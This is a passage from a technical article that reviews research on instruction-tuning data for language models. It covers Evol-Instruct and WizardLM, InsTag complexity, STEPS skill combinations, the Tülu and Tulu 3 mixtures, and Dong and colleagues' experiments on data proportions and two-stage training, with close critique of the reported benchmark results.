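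| Complicate the input | Add material such as a table, a formula or code | More requirements, often more knowledge |
| Write a new instruction | Invent a rarer request in the same domain | A wider range of subjects |

The first five prompts require ChatGPT to keep the result reasonable and add only 10 to 20 words, so difficulty rises gradually. The sixth requires an instruction of similar length and difficulty to the old one.

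ChatGPT then answers the new instruction. The researchers discard a rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original.
- The response contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, a sign that ChatGPT couldn't answer.
- The response consists only of punctuation and very common words such as "the".
- The rewrite copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

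If a rewrite fails, the original instruction goes back into the pool for the next round. Four rounds produced about 250,000 instructions. Rewriting all 52,000 original instructions four times would give 260,000, counting the originals. If the 250,000 also includes the originals, the rules removed only about 5% of the rewrites.

None of the rules checks whether a response is correct. If ChatGPT confidently gives a wrong answer to a hard question, the example stays in the dataset. Such answers probably become more common as the questions get harder.

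The final dataset mixes instructions from every round, so it contains easy requests as well as hard ones. The method also works on other starting material, and *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to programming.

### One request after three rewrites

The example below starts from a real Alpaca instruction. The rewrites are invented.

| Version | Instruction | Knowledge demanded | Requirements |
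|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Give three tips for staying healthy. | Everyday | 2 |
| Add constraints | Give three tips for staying healthy that cost nothing and take under ten minutes a day. | Unchanged | 4 |
| Make concrete | Give three tips for managing type 2 diabetes that cost nothing and take under ten minutes a day. | Higher | 4 |
| Deepen | Give three tips for managing type 2 diabetes that cost nothing and take under ten minutes a day, and explain how each affects insulin resistance. | Higher again | 5 |

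Adding constraints to an instruction increases only the number of requirements. Replacing "staying healthy" with a particular disease increases only the knowledge needed to answer, and asking for an explanation increases both. FLASK's difficulty scale mostly rates knowledge, so an instruction with added constraints should get the same level as the original.

Harder instructions nearly always lead to longer, more explanatory responses. One sentence can answer the original request, but the last version needs several paragraphs, with reasons.

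### WizardLM against Vicuna and ChatGPT

To compare their data with ShareGPT, the researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the 250,000 examples, the same as the number of conversations used to train Vicuna. They also replaced Alpaca's responses with new ones from ChatGPT, so that the older model that wrote them wouldn't affect the results. Annotators ranked the models' answers to the Vicuna Team's 80 questions and to a new test set of 218 instructions covering 29 skills. They didn't know which model had written each answer.

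WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the new test set of 218 instructions and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own questions. If about a fifth of the comparisons ended in ties, the margin of error on the new test set is about 12 points, so the larger lead is borderline. The smaller lead could easily be chance.

WizardLM won 28.0% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and lost 40.8%, but on the most difficult instructions it won 42.9% and lost 35.0%. That lead of 7.9 points would be within the margin of error even if all 218 instructions counted as difficult. GPT-4, unlike the annotators, rated ChatGPT's answers to these instructions higher. A 7B model trained to imitate ChatGPT probably didn't surpass it on the hardest questions. Annotators may have had trouble checking the answers, as crowd workers did when they overrated the imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues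 tested. The abstract of the 2024 version of *WizardLM* claims an advantage only over models such as Alpaca and Vicuna.

WizardLM also beat Alpaca, but neither comparison isolates the effect of instruction difficulty, because ShareGPT and Alpaca differ from Evol-Instruct in other ways.

### Little difference on FLASK

Ye and colleagues compared the five LLaMA 13B models and found no significant difference between ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct, even though Evol-Instruct's instructions are harder. In a second comparison, they graded the public 13B versions of Vicuna and WizardLM. The hard questions in the table are the 89 at FLASK's expert level.

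| Skill | Vicuna | WizardLM | Vicuna, hard questions | WizardLM, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Robustness | 2.26 | 2.41 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| Logical Correctness | 2.57 | 2.70 | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Logical Efficiency | 2.85 | 2.97 | 2.94 | 2.88 |
| Factuality | 3.37 | 3.38 | 2.62 | 2.44 |
| Commonsense Understanding | 3.48 | 3.55 | 2.75 | 2.63 |
| Comprehension | 3.54 | 3.62 | 2.88 | 3.08 |
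| Insightfulness | 3.03 | 3.04 | 2.58 | 2.50 |
| Completeness | 3.44 | 3.41 | 2.83 | 3.03 |
| Metacognition | 3.45 | 3.88 | 2.26 | 3.84 |
| Readability | 4.65 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Conciseness | 4.36 | 4.45 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Harmlessness | 4.50 | 4.81 | 2.67 | 5.00 |

WizardLM scored higher on eleven of the twelve skills, but half of its total lead comes from Metacognition and Harmlessness. Its lead on the other ten averages 0.07 points. Its 0.13-point lead on Logical Correctness is within the margin of about 0.2 estimated earlier for a typical skill.

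Excluding Metacognition and Harmlessness, the two models have almost exactly the same average on the hard questions, even though training on difficult instructions should help most there. WizardLM is ahead on three of the remaining skills, behind on five and level on two.

The large gaps in Metacognition and Harmlessness probably have little to do with reasoning. Both skills depend on recognising when to admit a limit or refuse, which a model learns from the responses. Difficult instructions may have led ChatGPT to describe its limits at length, and the rule against short apologies would not have removed such responses. The evidence is also thin, because only twelve of the hard questions seem to have tested Harmlessness, judging by its averages on them, which are all multiples of one-twelfth.

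Ye and colleagues conclude that complex instructions have no significant effect when the base model, teacher and training setup are the same. But the two models differed in more than instruction difficulty.

The amount of training data is the most obvious difference. Ye and colleagues report 250,000 examples for WizardLM 13B and 70,000 for Vicuna, but ShareGPT's examples are whole conversations. By the average lengths given earlier, 250,000 Evol-Instruct responses contain about 87 million tokens, while the public copy of ShareGPT contains roughly 190 million. WizardLM may therefore have matched Vicuna with less text, which would count in favour of harder instructions. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists only 70,000 examples for the same WizardLM model, which would make the imbalance even larger.

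The ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct instructions may also have been similar, because a later edition of Evol-Instruct contains rewritten ShareGPT requests as well as rewritten Alpaca ones. If the 13B model was trained on some of these, the comparison is partly between ShareGPT requests and harder versions of them.

The test set slightly favours WizardLM, because more of FLASK's questions come from the WizardLM researchers' test set than from Vicuna's.

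Finally, LLaMA 13B may have been too weak to benefit from difficult examples, and a stronger base model might have shown a difference. Both models scored more than a point below GPT-3.5 on Logical Correctness, and neither could be expected to surpass ChatGPT by training on its responses. When Ye and colleagues compared models from 7B to 65B, the larger ones came closer to GPT-3.5 mainly on the easiest questions.

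### Similar averages, different strengths

Lu and colleagues list MT-Bench scores by type of task for WizardLM 13B and two versions of Vicuna 13B. These scores may show differences that the overall scores hide.

| MT-Bench task | WizardLM | Vicuna v1.1 | Vicuna v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.00 | 2.95 | 3.25 |
| Mathematics | 3.75 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| Reasoning | 5.25 | 4.65 | 5.85 |
| Extracting information | 4.90 | 6.40 | 5.55 |
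| Science and engineering | 7.70 | 8.55 | 7.98 |
| Humanities | 9.70 | 9.45 | 9.45 |
| Writing | 8.12 | 8.05 | 9.25 |
| Roleplay | 7.40 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average | 6.35 | 6.31 | 6.39 |

WizardLM beat both versions of Vicuna in coding and mathematics and lost to both in extraction and science. These results are consistent with WizardLM's small lead in all three Logical Thinking skills on FLASK and with the makeup of Evol-Instruct, which puts more weight on Logical Thinking than ShareGPT does.

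However, each type of task has only ten questions, each with a follow-up, and the grading is inconsistent. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade another model three times, that model's extraction score ranged from 6.20 to 7.35. The advantage in coding and mathematics is plausible but small enough to be noise. If it is real, it could come from harder instructions, more technical subjects, or both.

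### Counting intentions

Lu and colleagues developed InsTag, a method that can show whether Evol-Instruct also contains more requirements, which FLASK's scale can't. ChatGPT labels each request with short tags for the user's intentions and the subject, without a fixed list to choose from. For example, it tagged a request in the WizardLM data for three healthy breakfast foods with food recommendation, quantity and health.

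ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 different tags across 17 datasets, but many were rare or variants of one another. Lu and colleagues dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times and merged tags with nearly the same meaning, which left about 6,600. GPT-4 checked 2,000 tagged requests and found that 96.1% of the requests had only correct tags. In a separate check, it judged that a tag kept the same meaning across requests in 86.6% of cases.

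If $T_i$ is the set of tags on example $i$, $n$ is the number of examples in a dataset, and $T$ is the set of all tags found across the datasets, then

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{|T_1 \cup T_2 \cup \dots \cup T_n|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{complexity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |T_i|$$

Diversity is the share of all tags that occur at least once in the dataset, and complexity is the average number of tags per example. Adding a hundred more requests for three healthy breakfast foods would leave diversity unchanged, because they add no new tags. A request to prove a difficult theorem might have only two tags, so its complexity would be low even though it requires expert knowledge.

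By this measure, the rewritten Alpaca instructions are more complex than the originals. Together with FLASK's ratings, this suggests that Evol-Instruct added requirements to the instructions and increased the knowledge needed to answer them.

### Six thousand complex examples

Lu and colleagues then used the tags to select training data from a pool of ShareGPT, UltraChat and two Evol-Instruct sets, one based on Alpaca and one on ShareGPT. The pool had 306,044 examples, with an average of 4.48 tags each.

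The selection procedure sorts the pool by number of tags, from most to least. It goes down the list and takes an example only if the example has a tag that the current pass hasn't yet covered. At the end of the list, it clears the record of covered tags and starts another pass, stopping once it has 6,000 examples. The selected examples cover every tag in the pool and average 16.56 tags each.

LLaMA 13B scored 6.44 on MT-Bench after training on this selection. Vicuna v1.3, trained on about 125,000 examples, scored 6.39, and WizardLM scored 6.35. The new model's score had a standard deviation of 0.04 across repeated gradings, so these leads are too small to mean much. But matching Vicuna with a twentieth of the examples is impressive.

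To separate complexity from diversity, Lu and colleagues made ten sets of 6,000 examples that all covered every tag but averaged between 6.7 and 16.6 tags per example. Scores tended to rise with the number of tags, though not at every step. All ten sets beat random samples, which had about 4.5 tags per example but covered only 71.9% of the tags, so lower complexity may not fully explain their lower scores. When the researchers held complexity at about five tags per example and varied coverage, scores also rose with coverage, but changed little between 50% and 90%.

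The experiment with ten sets comes close to testing complexity alone, but the length of the conversations could still explain the trend. ChatGPT tagged each request in a conversation separately, and complexity is the number of tags in the whole conversation, so ten simple questions on different subjects could count as one very complex example. The sets with the most tags probably contain the longest conversations and therefore more response text. Repeating the comparison with single-turn instructions and equal numbers of response tokens would show whether complexity matters on its own.

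### Combining skills on newer models

*Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes STEPS, a later method that builds instructions around combinations of skills. Its skills, such as debugging code or managing software dependencies, are narrower than FLASK's twelve.

The researchers label existing instructions with skills and count how often each pair of skills occurs together. They use these counts to arrange the skills in a tree, with closely related skills on neighbouring branches. To build a combination, they start with one skill and repeatedly add the one that contributes the most new information about the tree's structure. The search begins on nearby branches and gradually widens, so that the skills are varied but still make sense together. GPT-4.1 then receives an existing example for each skill and writes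 a new instruction that needs all the skills, along with the response.

One of the resulting instructions combines mathematical optimisation with handling data objects. The task is to write code that calculates the dimensions of a safe-deposit compartment from their sum and the compartment's volume, checks them and stores them in a database. The instruction is complex but doesn't require expert knowledge, because the mathematics is school algebra and the programming is routine.

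Wei and colleagues used 4,000 of these examples to train the base Llama 3 8B model and Meta's tuned version, which already follows instructions well. For comparison, they used Alpaca and Instruct-SkillMix, which combines skills at random. WildBench tests models on difficult requests from real users, and its scores can be negative.

| Further training | Examples | MT-Bench, base | MT-Bench, tuned | WildBench, base | WildBench, tuned |
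|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.04 | 6.94 | −25.7 | 34.2 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 4.13 | 5.04 | −6.1 | 5.0 |
| Instruct-SkillMix | 4,000 | 4.55 | 7.15 | 19.7 | 30.8 |
| STEPS | 4,000 | 4.66 | 7.35 | 23.0 | 36.3 |

Alpaca improved the base model but seriously damaged the tuned one, whereas STEPS improved both. Elsewhere, STEPS helped already tuned models less consistently. It raised the WildBench scores of the tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B by less than half a point, and it lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score from 6.63 to 6.23.

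Wei and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's many single-skill instructions made the tuned models forget how to handle complex ones. Alpaca's responses are at least as likely a cause. A tuned Llama 3 already writes fuller and better answers than Alpaca's, so training it on 52,000 Alpaca examples would make its answers worse. The STEPS examples, by contrast, were written by GPT-4.1. Tuning on Alpaca's instructions with new answers from GPT-4.1 would show how much of the damage the instructions cause.

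The main result of another experiment by Wei and colleagues has the same problem. A model trained on 4,000 single-skill instructions scored −22.8 on WildBench, and adding 500 examples that each combined two skills raised the score to 23.9. They interpret this as a threshold beyond which models can handle combinations. But the single-skill instructions seem to come from existing data, so the 500 new examples may mainly have taught the model to answer like GPT-4.1.

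Comparing two skills with six is fairer, because both sets have the same number of new examples and the same writer. With six skills per instruction, the score was 27.2, or 3.3 points higher than with two. A mixture of all levels, from one skill to six, scored 31.5, although it may have contained more examples. The results suggest that complexity helps a little, and that simple instructions are worth keeping alongside complex ones.

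Adding skills can also make the tuned model worse. When the researchers let the search combine skills from anywhere in the tree and trained on the resulting instructions, the tuned Llama 3's WildBench score fell from 34.2 to 29.3.

### When difficulty helps

A comparison on two newer base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gives better evidence about Evol-Instruct itself. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports results for both models after training on GPT4-Alpaca, which has Alpaca's original instructions, and on the 70,000-example Evol-Instruct set with low-quality examples removed, as well as results for the most difficult tenth of each dataset.

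Difficulty has yet another meaning here. The measure, called instruction-following difficulty, compares how unexpected a response $y$ is to a model with and without the instruction $x$:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

In the earlier example, the response "Red." had a perplexity of 1.8 after the instruction to name a primary colour. If its perplexity without the instruction were 9, the ratio would be 0.2, meaning the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A ratio near 1 means the instruction hardly helps predict it. Superfiltering, a selection method, uses a small model to find examples with high ratios.

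| Base model | Training data | GSM8K, all examples | GSM8K, hardest tenth | MMLU, all examples | MMLU, hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT4-Alpaca | 47.5 | 53.4 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Evol-Instruct | 55.4 | 50.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT4-Alpaca | 18.7 | 26.8 | 51.4 | 55.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Evol-Instruct | 32.4 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 56.0 |

Models tuned on all the Evol-Instruct examples scored 8 and 14 points higher in arithmetic than those tuned on all of GPT4-Alpaca, but almost the same on MMLU. The arithmetic gains are too large to be chance if the scores come from the full GSM8K test. A better teacher model can't explain them either, because Evol-Instruct's responses come from ChatGPT and GPT4-Alpaca's come from the stronger GPT-4. But Evol-Instruct's responses are about twice as long and probably contain more worked-out reasoning, so the benefit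 may come from the reasoning that ChatGPT writes in response to harder instructions.

Training on only the hardest tenth of GPT4-Alpaca improved arithmetic in both models, while training on only the hardest tenth of Evol-Instruct made it worse. Perhaps Evol-Instruct was already difficult enough, and discarding the rest mostly removed useful examples. MMLU scores rose in all four cases, possibly just because less training caused less forgetting. Training on a random tenth of each dataset would have helped separate the effect of difficulty from that of dataset size.

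Difficult examples aren't necessarily instructive ones either. The same study measured how much each example, placed in the prompt, helped a model with related instructions. Only 10.1% of the hardest tenth of GPT4-Alpaca were also among the most helpful tenth, about what chance would produce, and the figure for Evol-Instruct was 14.4%. (The abstract says that difficulty and helpfulness are negatively correlated, but the rank correlations reported in the paper are weakly positive, at 0.39 and 0.26.)

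Harder instructions seem to help most when the existing ones are as simple as Alpaca's and the model needs practice with multi-step reasoning. They add much less to data like ShareGPT, which already contains varied requests and long, detailed responses. They are unlikely to teach a model many new facts, since the MMLU scores are nearly equal.

Any benefit also depends on the teacher, because a model can learn from a difficult instruction only if the response is good enough to imitate. Evol-Instruct's filters catch refusals but not mistakes. A developer repeating the process today could use a much stronger teacher than the ChatGPT of 2023 and keep rewriting the instructions until even that teacher began to get them wrong.

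## Mixing datasets and choosing proportions

Each of the five datasets strengthens some abilities and neglects or weakens others, so developers usually combine several. Wang and colleagues tried two mixtures. The first, the human mixture, contains FLAN V2, Dolly, Open Assistant and CoT (academic tasks with written-out explanations). The second adds GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. They named the models trained on the second mixture Tülu.

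### The Tülu mixtures

The table compares LLaMA 13B after training on each mixture and on ShareGPT, the best single dataset. The second column of scores gives the best result on each test from any of the seven datasets used alone.

| Test | ShareGPT | Best of the seven datasets | Human mixture | Human-and-GPT mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| GSM8K | 27.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
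| BBH | 40.4 | 41.9 | 39.6 | 43.3 |
| TydiQA | 30.5 | 47.8 | 47.0 | 45.6 |
| HumanEval | 34.1 | 36.6 | 25.0 | 35.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 70.5 | 70.5 | 35.0 | 56.5 |
| Average | 42.0 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 45.2 |

On the first five tests, the larger mixture either beat its best component or came within about two points of it. On GSM8K, the mixture scored 40.5, about the same as the model tuned on CoT alone and well above the seven separate models' mean of 21.4.

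AlpacaEval is the exception. The model tuned on the mixture has a win rate there 14 points below that of the model tuned on ShareGPT. A maths problem and a programming task look different, so a model can learn a separate way of answering each. An academic question and a user's request can look much the same, but the mixture answers the question in a few words and the request in several paragraphs, so the model probably learned to write answers of a length in between.

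Wang and colleagues joined the datasets together and left the choice of proportions to later work. The resulting proportions depend on whether they are measured in examples or response tokens. ShareGPT supplies 34% of the examples in the larger mixture but about 86% of the response tokens, based on the average lengths given earlier.

The mixture's advantage nearly disappears in the largest model. At 65B, the mixture averages 56.7 and ShareGPT 56.3. ShareGPT does at least as well on every test except TydiQA, where it scores 31.6 and the mixture scores 56.6. TydiQA penalises long answers, so the mixture's small lead at this size may come mostly from training the model when to be brief.

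### How each ability grows with its own data

The Tülu experiments show what happens when a developer uses all the available data, but not how much of each kind a model needs. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) varied the amounts of ShareGPT for general chat, Code-Alpaca for programming, and GSM8K RFT for mathematics. GSM8K RFT contains many different worked solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,500 training questions, about 110,000 in total.

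LLaMA models were trained on each full dataset, then on a quarter of it, a sixteenth and so on. Each score cell in the table gives the 7B model's result, then the 33B model's.

| Share used | Maths examples | GSM8K | Code examples | HumanEval | Chat examples | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 430 | 12.7 / 29.2 | 78 | 5.5 / 14.0 | 336 | 4.00 / 2.30 |
| 1/64 | 1,720 | 22.7 / 44.6 | 312 | 9.1 / 18.6 | 1,344 | 5.11 / 5.99 |
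| 1/16 | 6,883 | 35.9 / 54.6 | 1,251 | 12.2 / 22.0 | 5,378 | 5.61 / 6.17 |
| 1/4 | 27,535 | 43.4 / 56.1 | 5,005 | 11.6 / 25.6 | 21,515 | 5.85 / 6.66 |
| All | 110,142 | 49.1 / 57.9 | 20,022 | 18.4 / 26.8 | 86,060 | 5.88 / 6.63 |

General chat improves quickly up to about 1,300 examples and slowly after that. Dong and colleagues describe a plateau after roughly a thousand examples, but this slightly overstates the slowdown, since both models gained at least another 0.6 points on MT-Bench, mostly before reaching a quarter of the data.

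The 7B model's mathematics score kept improving up to the full dataset. In the 33B model, the first 6,883 examples brought the score to 54.6, and sixteen times as many examples raised it by only 3.3 points. Mathematics therefore also levels off, but the amount of data at which it does so depends on the base model. The later examples were largely new solutions to questions the model had already seen.

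Coding performance improved fairly steadily in the 33B model and irregularly in the smaller ones. Dong and colleagues suggest that Code-Alpaca's tasks differ from HumanEval's, and that a larger model is better at transferring what the two have in common.

### When datasets help or hinder each other

Dong and colleagues then combined the three datasets, taking the same share of each, and compared the results with those of training on one dataset alone.

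| Model and share used | GSM8K, alone | Mixed | HumanEval, alone | Mixed | MT-Bench, alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1/256 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 4.00 | 4.11 |
| 33B, 1/256 | 29.2 | 36.5 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 2.30 | 4.58 |
| 7B, all | 49.1 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.6 | 5.88 | 5.76 |
| 33B, all | 57.9 | 56.7 | 26.8 | 18.9 | 6.63 | 6.07 |

Mixing different kinds of data raised every score when data were scarce but lowered every score when they were plentiful. Dong and colleagues conclude that, in large amounts, the different kinds act as noise for each other.

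A simpler possible explanation for the first half of that conclusion is that the mixed models did better just because they had more training. At the smallest size, the mixed set has 844 examples, the maths set 430 and the code set 78. With three epochs and batches of 16, training on the mixed set updates the model's parameters about 158 times, compared with only about 15 times for the code set alone. A fair control would give the single-ability models the same number of updates as the mixed models.

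The conflicts at full size are small or uncertain. On the full GSM8K test, the margin of error for a difference between scores near 50% is about 3.8 points, and neither loss exceeds 1.6. On HumanEval, the 33B model loses 13 of 164 problems, or about 8 points, which is slightly inside the 9-point margin. For the 13B model, two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether mixing lowered the HumanEval score. Still, almost all the differences go in the same direction, and the 33B model's drop of more than half a point on MT-Bench is fairly large.

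To test whether the amounts or the ratio caused the conflicts, the researchers kept all the maths and code data and varied the amount of ShareGPT. The 7B model's GSM8K score stayed between 47.2 and 48.5 whether the mixture contained 336 conversations or 86,060. Its MT-Bench score fell from 5.76 to 4.69 as the number of conversations decreased. Each ability therefore depended mainly on the amount of its own data, and the ratio to other data mattered little.

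Code was again less regular, possibly because ShareGPT isn't purely general chat. When Dong and colleagues used InsTag's labels to remove conversations about code or mathematics, the set shrank from 86,000 to 63,000 and the conflicts became milder. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, similarly found that nearly 30% of ShareGPT is about coding. Two programming datasets with different styles may conflict more than programming and arithmetic do.

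### Training in two stages

A developer can also train on the datasets one after another, but then the order matters. When Dong and colleagues trained the 7B model on maths last, it scored 48.2 on GSM8K and no more than 4.7 on MT-Bench. When they trained it on general chat last, it was good at conversation but lost much of its arithmetic ability.

The proposed solution, Dual-stage Mixed Fine-tuning, trains first on all the code and maths data. The second stage uses all of ShareGPT plus a small sample of the first-stage data to limit forgetting. In the main experiment, that sample was 1/256 of the data, or 508 examples. The table gives results for the 7B model, then the 33B model.

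| Order of training | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 47.5 / 56.7 | 14.6 / 18.9 | 5.76 / 6.07 |
| Code, then maths, then chat | 31.4 / 47.3 | 15.9 / 24.8 | 5.72 / 6.73 |
| Code and maths together, then chat | 32.6 / 44.2 | 15.2 / 24.4 | 6.02 / 6.43 |
| Code and maths, then chat with a reminder | 41.9 / 56.4 | 17.7 / 25.0 | 6.08 / 6.73 |

The reminder restored nearly all the arithmetic ability that the 33B model had lost to general chat training. The 7B model recovered about 9 points, and three different random reminders gave almost the same score. Larger reminders improved arithmetic and code further but gradually weakened conversation, so the right size depends on which skills the developer needs.

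Training the 7B model on 430 maths examples alone brought it to only 12.7 on GSM8K, but including the same number in the reminder raised its score from 32.6 to 41.9. Training on conversations therefore can't have erased everything the model had learned from the maths data. Much of what it seemed to have forgotten was still there, and a few hundred examples were enough to make it usable again.

Developers disagree about which data to train on first. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage of varied instructions and a second with much more mathematics and code, roughly the reverse of Dong and colleagues' plan. Both plans use mixed data in the second stage, and that may matter more than the order.

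### Teaching skills or bringing them out

Researchers disagree about how much tuning can teach a model. The LIMA paper argues that 1,000 good examples can bring out what a model learned in pretraining. Dong and colleagues' results for general chat fit this view, since about 1,300 examples were enough for most of the improvement.

Their results for mathematics seem to contradict it. The 7B model's GSM8K score almost quadrupled as the number of examples rose from 430 to 110,142, which is hard to explain as a change of style. But the improvement was mostly limited to one kind of word problem. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of harder high-school competition problems, the score rose only from 2.0% to 4.4% over the same range.

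The base model also limits how much the same data can help. Before tuning, LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B solved 10% and 12% of Wang and colleagues' GSM8K questions. After training on the same human-and-GPT mixture, they solved 25% and 37%. Since the two models started almost level, the larger gain must come from something in Llama 2 that its untuned score didn't measure. Llama 2 was pretrained on twice as much text.

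Tuning the 65B model on the mixture raised its GSM8K score by 9 points but its MMLU score by only 0.5, and it lowered its BBH score by 3.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that tuning doesn't strengthen abilities that the base model already has in full.

A newer base model shows the same division between knowledge and skill. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 939,344 examples of Tulu 3's instruction-tuning mixture and, separately, on a sample of about a tenth of them. IF-Eval tests whether a model's output meets requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

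| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 65.0 | 50.6 | 34.8 | 12.5 |
| A tenth of the Tulu 3 mixture | 63.3 | 65.9 | 50.6 | 66.0 |
| The whole mixture | 62.9 | 74.4 | 58.5 | 74.1 |

More data did not raise scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge. The first 100,000 examples produced most of the gain on the other three tests, but the rest of the mixture still added about 8 points to each. Instruction following kept improving far beyond 1,000 examples, even though LIMA suggested that this ability needed the fewest. However, IF-Eval's exact requirements are more demanding than ordinary conversation, and the mixture contains about 30,000 examples written to practise them.

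Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, looked for the effects of tuning in results from 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, including IF-Eval, BBH and MATH. GPT-4o mini listed the skills each question requires, and the researchers grouped the lists into 100 skills. They then used a statistical model to estimate each language model's mastery of each skill from 0 to 1, accounting for question difficulty. Three human annotators checked 780 skill-question pairs and accepted 83.6% by majority vote.

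The data included 81 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Average mastery was more than 0.01 higher in the tuned versions for 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower for 36. After correcting for the 100 comparisons, Arda and colleagues found significant differences in 14 skills. Eleven were gains, mostly in following instructions, and the three losses were no larger than 0.06. The average gain was 0.126 across the skills that come mainly from IF-Eval.

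This pattern fits the view that tuning mainly changes how a model responds to instructions, but it doesn't show that tuning can't teach mathematics. The 81 tuned models had different training data, some of which may have included little mathematics, and the strict correction could hide modest gains. Arda and colleagues also note that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, since some of the tuned versions may also have had reinforcement learning or other training.

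The results support a weaker version of LIMA's claim. Tuning adds little general knowledge, and a small dataset is enough for ordinary conversation. But more examples make a model more reliable at arithmetic, code and precise instructions, up to a level that the base model largely determines. To test more cleanly whether tuning teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones, researchers could give the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem. If tuning mostly helped with problems that the base model occasionally solved, it would be bringing out an existing ability. Gains on problems that the base model never solved would be better evidence of teaching.

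### What remains of the five datasets in Tulu 3

*Tulu 3* shows how developers were using the early datasets by late 2024. The table lists the closest counterpart to each one in the *Tulu 3* instruction-tuning mixture.

| Early dataset | Relative in Tulu 3's mixture | Examples | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | A sample of FLAN V2 itself | 89,982 | 9.6% |
| Alpaca | None | 0 | 0% |
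| Code-Alpaca and Evol-Instruct | Evol CodeAlpaca | 107,276 | 11.4% |
| ShareGPT | WildChat, as a replacement | 100,000 | 10.6% |

Evol CodeAlpaca applies Evol-Instruct's rewriting to programming tasks like Code-Alpaca's. The Tulu 3 researchers removed some of its examples because they overlapped with benchmark questions. Earlier models trained on the unfiltered version may therefore have had inflated programming scores.

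They left out ShareGPT because its users hadn't given consent. They also removed the ShareGPT portion of another collection and rejected a third collection that drew on ShareGPT. The conversations from WildChat are with GPT-4.

The mixture doesn't include Alpaca, but about 30% of it was made with Alpaca's basic method. The researchers had a model write about 285,000 new examples for mathematics, programming and precise instructions. To avoid repetitive tasks, they gave the model descriptions of imaginary people, such as a researcher who works on neural networks, and asked for a problem from that person's point of view. They used about 250,000 descriptions, whereas Alpaca showed its model a few example tasks at a time from a set of 175.

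To decide how much mathematics to include, they first trained models on mathematics alone to see how high the scores could go. They then adjusted the mixture over several rounds to bring the general model closer to those scores. They held back a second set of tests to check whether they had fitted the mixture too closely to the tests they used to adjust it.

Tulu 3 also avoids some of the compromise that lowered the first Tülu models' win rate, because instruction tuning is no longer the final stage. The 8B model scored only 12.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 after instruction tuning, and training on pairs of better and worse answers then raised its score to 33.5. A developer who plans such a stage can choose the instruction-tuning mixture for other abilities and improve the style of open-ended answers later.

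### Labelling two whole mixtures

Djuhera and colleagues compared Tulu 3's mixture with SmolTalk, a collection of about 1.1 million examples that Hugging Face built for small conversational models. They labelled every example in both with Magpie, a set of prompts and tools. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label each example's task and the instruction's clarity and difficulty, and to grade the responses in multi-turn conversations from 0 to 5. For single-turn examples, a separate reward model scored how much better the response was than another model's answer to the same instruction.

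| | Tulu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Examples successfully labelled | 911,782 | 1,024,791 |
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 20% |
| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | about 10% | about 30% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 5% | 70% |
| Instructions rated good or excellent | over 80% | over 80% |

Labelling every example can reveal material that the source names don't indicate. Only 14.5% of SmolTalk comes from mathematics sources, but 23% of its examples received the mathematics label. Much of the difference probably comes from a set of general conversations that makes up 40% of the collection. A developer who set proportions by source would underestimate how much mathematics SmolTalk contains.

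In single-turn examples, clearer instructions usually had better responses. The relation was weaker in conversations, where a vague opening request often became clear after a follow-up. A filter that scores only the first message would therefore discard some useful conversations.

The annotator rated 50% of Tulu 3's instructions as hard and another 8% as very hard. Difficulty had almost no correlation with the quality of the instruction or response, so Djuhera and colleagues left it out of their selection rules.

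The quality labels depend on the annotator model. On samples of 30,000 examples, Qwen2 72B rated far more instructions as excellent than Llama did. Keeping only the instructions rated excellent would therefore produce a much larger dataset with Qwen2 than with Llama.

### Selecting by quality and by task

Djuhera and colleagues used the labels to build a combined dataset, TuluTalk. They first tried the selection on samples of about 100,000 examples from each source. They kept conversations with an instruction rated excellent and the top response grade, and single-turn examples with an instruction rated excellent and a response score above the median. About 80,000 examples remained.

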